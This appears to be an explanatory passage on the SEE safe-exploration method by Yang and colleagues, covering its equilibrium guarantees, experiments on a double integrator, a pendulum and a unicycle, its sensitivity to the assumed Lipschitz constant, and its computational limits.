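An equilibrium can still be much smaller than the true safe zone. By the paper's definitions, the full zone under the true dynamics is always an equilibrium, because a system with data from the whole zone could not improve the zone or the model. The exact version of SEE finds the smallest equilibrium because it builds up from its initial model. This is as far as the system can get through steps it can verify as safe.

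The experiments show how large the difference can be:

| System | State variables | State-action pairs | Rounds | Share of the true feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (position and speed) | 2 | 6,355 | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3,087 | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle at constant speed | 3 | 35,805 | 10 | 96% |

SEE violated no constraints in any of them. For the pendulum, the missing half may be impossible to reach safely from the initial model, or the simplified deletion rule may have stopped exploration early; Yang and colleagues do not determine which.

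SEE's results can change abruptly with its assumptions. The double integrator's true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. SEE still found the whole zone with an assumed value of 1.90, but only 1 per cent of it with 2.00. SEE also needs enough initial knowledge. It found the whole zone in the standard setup, which gave it the true dynamics within 2 grid units of the resting point, but less than half a per cent when the researchers reduced this distance to 1 unit.

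Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high Lipschitz constant and lowering it until exploration makes reasonable progress, without going below the true value. But progress does not show whether the constant is still high enough. If the constant is too low, SEE may rule out the true result of an action and declare an unsafe action safe. Yang and colleagues also describe a statistical method for estimating the constant from earlier data, but the estimate again depends on what the data cover.

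In the double-integrator tests, each initial set of possible results was centred on the true result, so the set was certain to contain it. An engineer who didn't know the true result would have to build these sets from uncertain physical parameters or earlier data. The theory also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the experimenter can start the system in any state. SEE therefore guarantees that the system will keep satisfying its constraints, but not that it can return to an earlier set. If a zone consists of separate parts, someone has to place the system in each of them.

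The grid also limits SEE. With N state-action pairs and at most M possible results per pair, the deletion step can take on the order of N³M³ operations. Halving the spacing of the double integrator's two state variables would multiply N and M by about four each, and the operations by about 4,000. For larger systems, Yang and colleagues propose using neural networks for both the zone and the model. This would avoid going through every pair, but G would then be a trained estimate, and a wrong value in an unvisited state could again make an unsafe action look safe.
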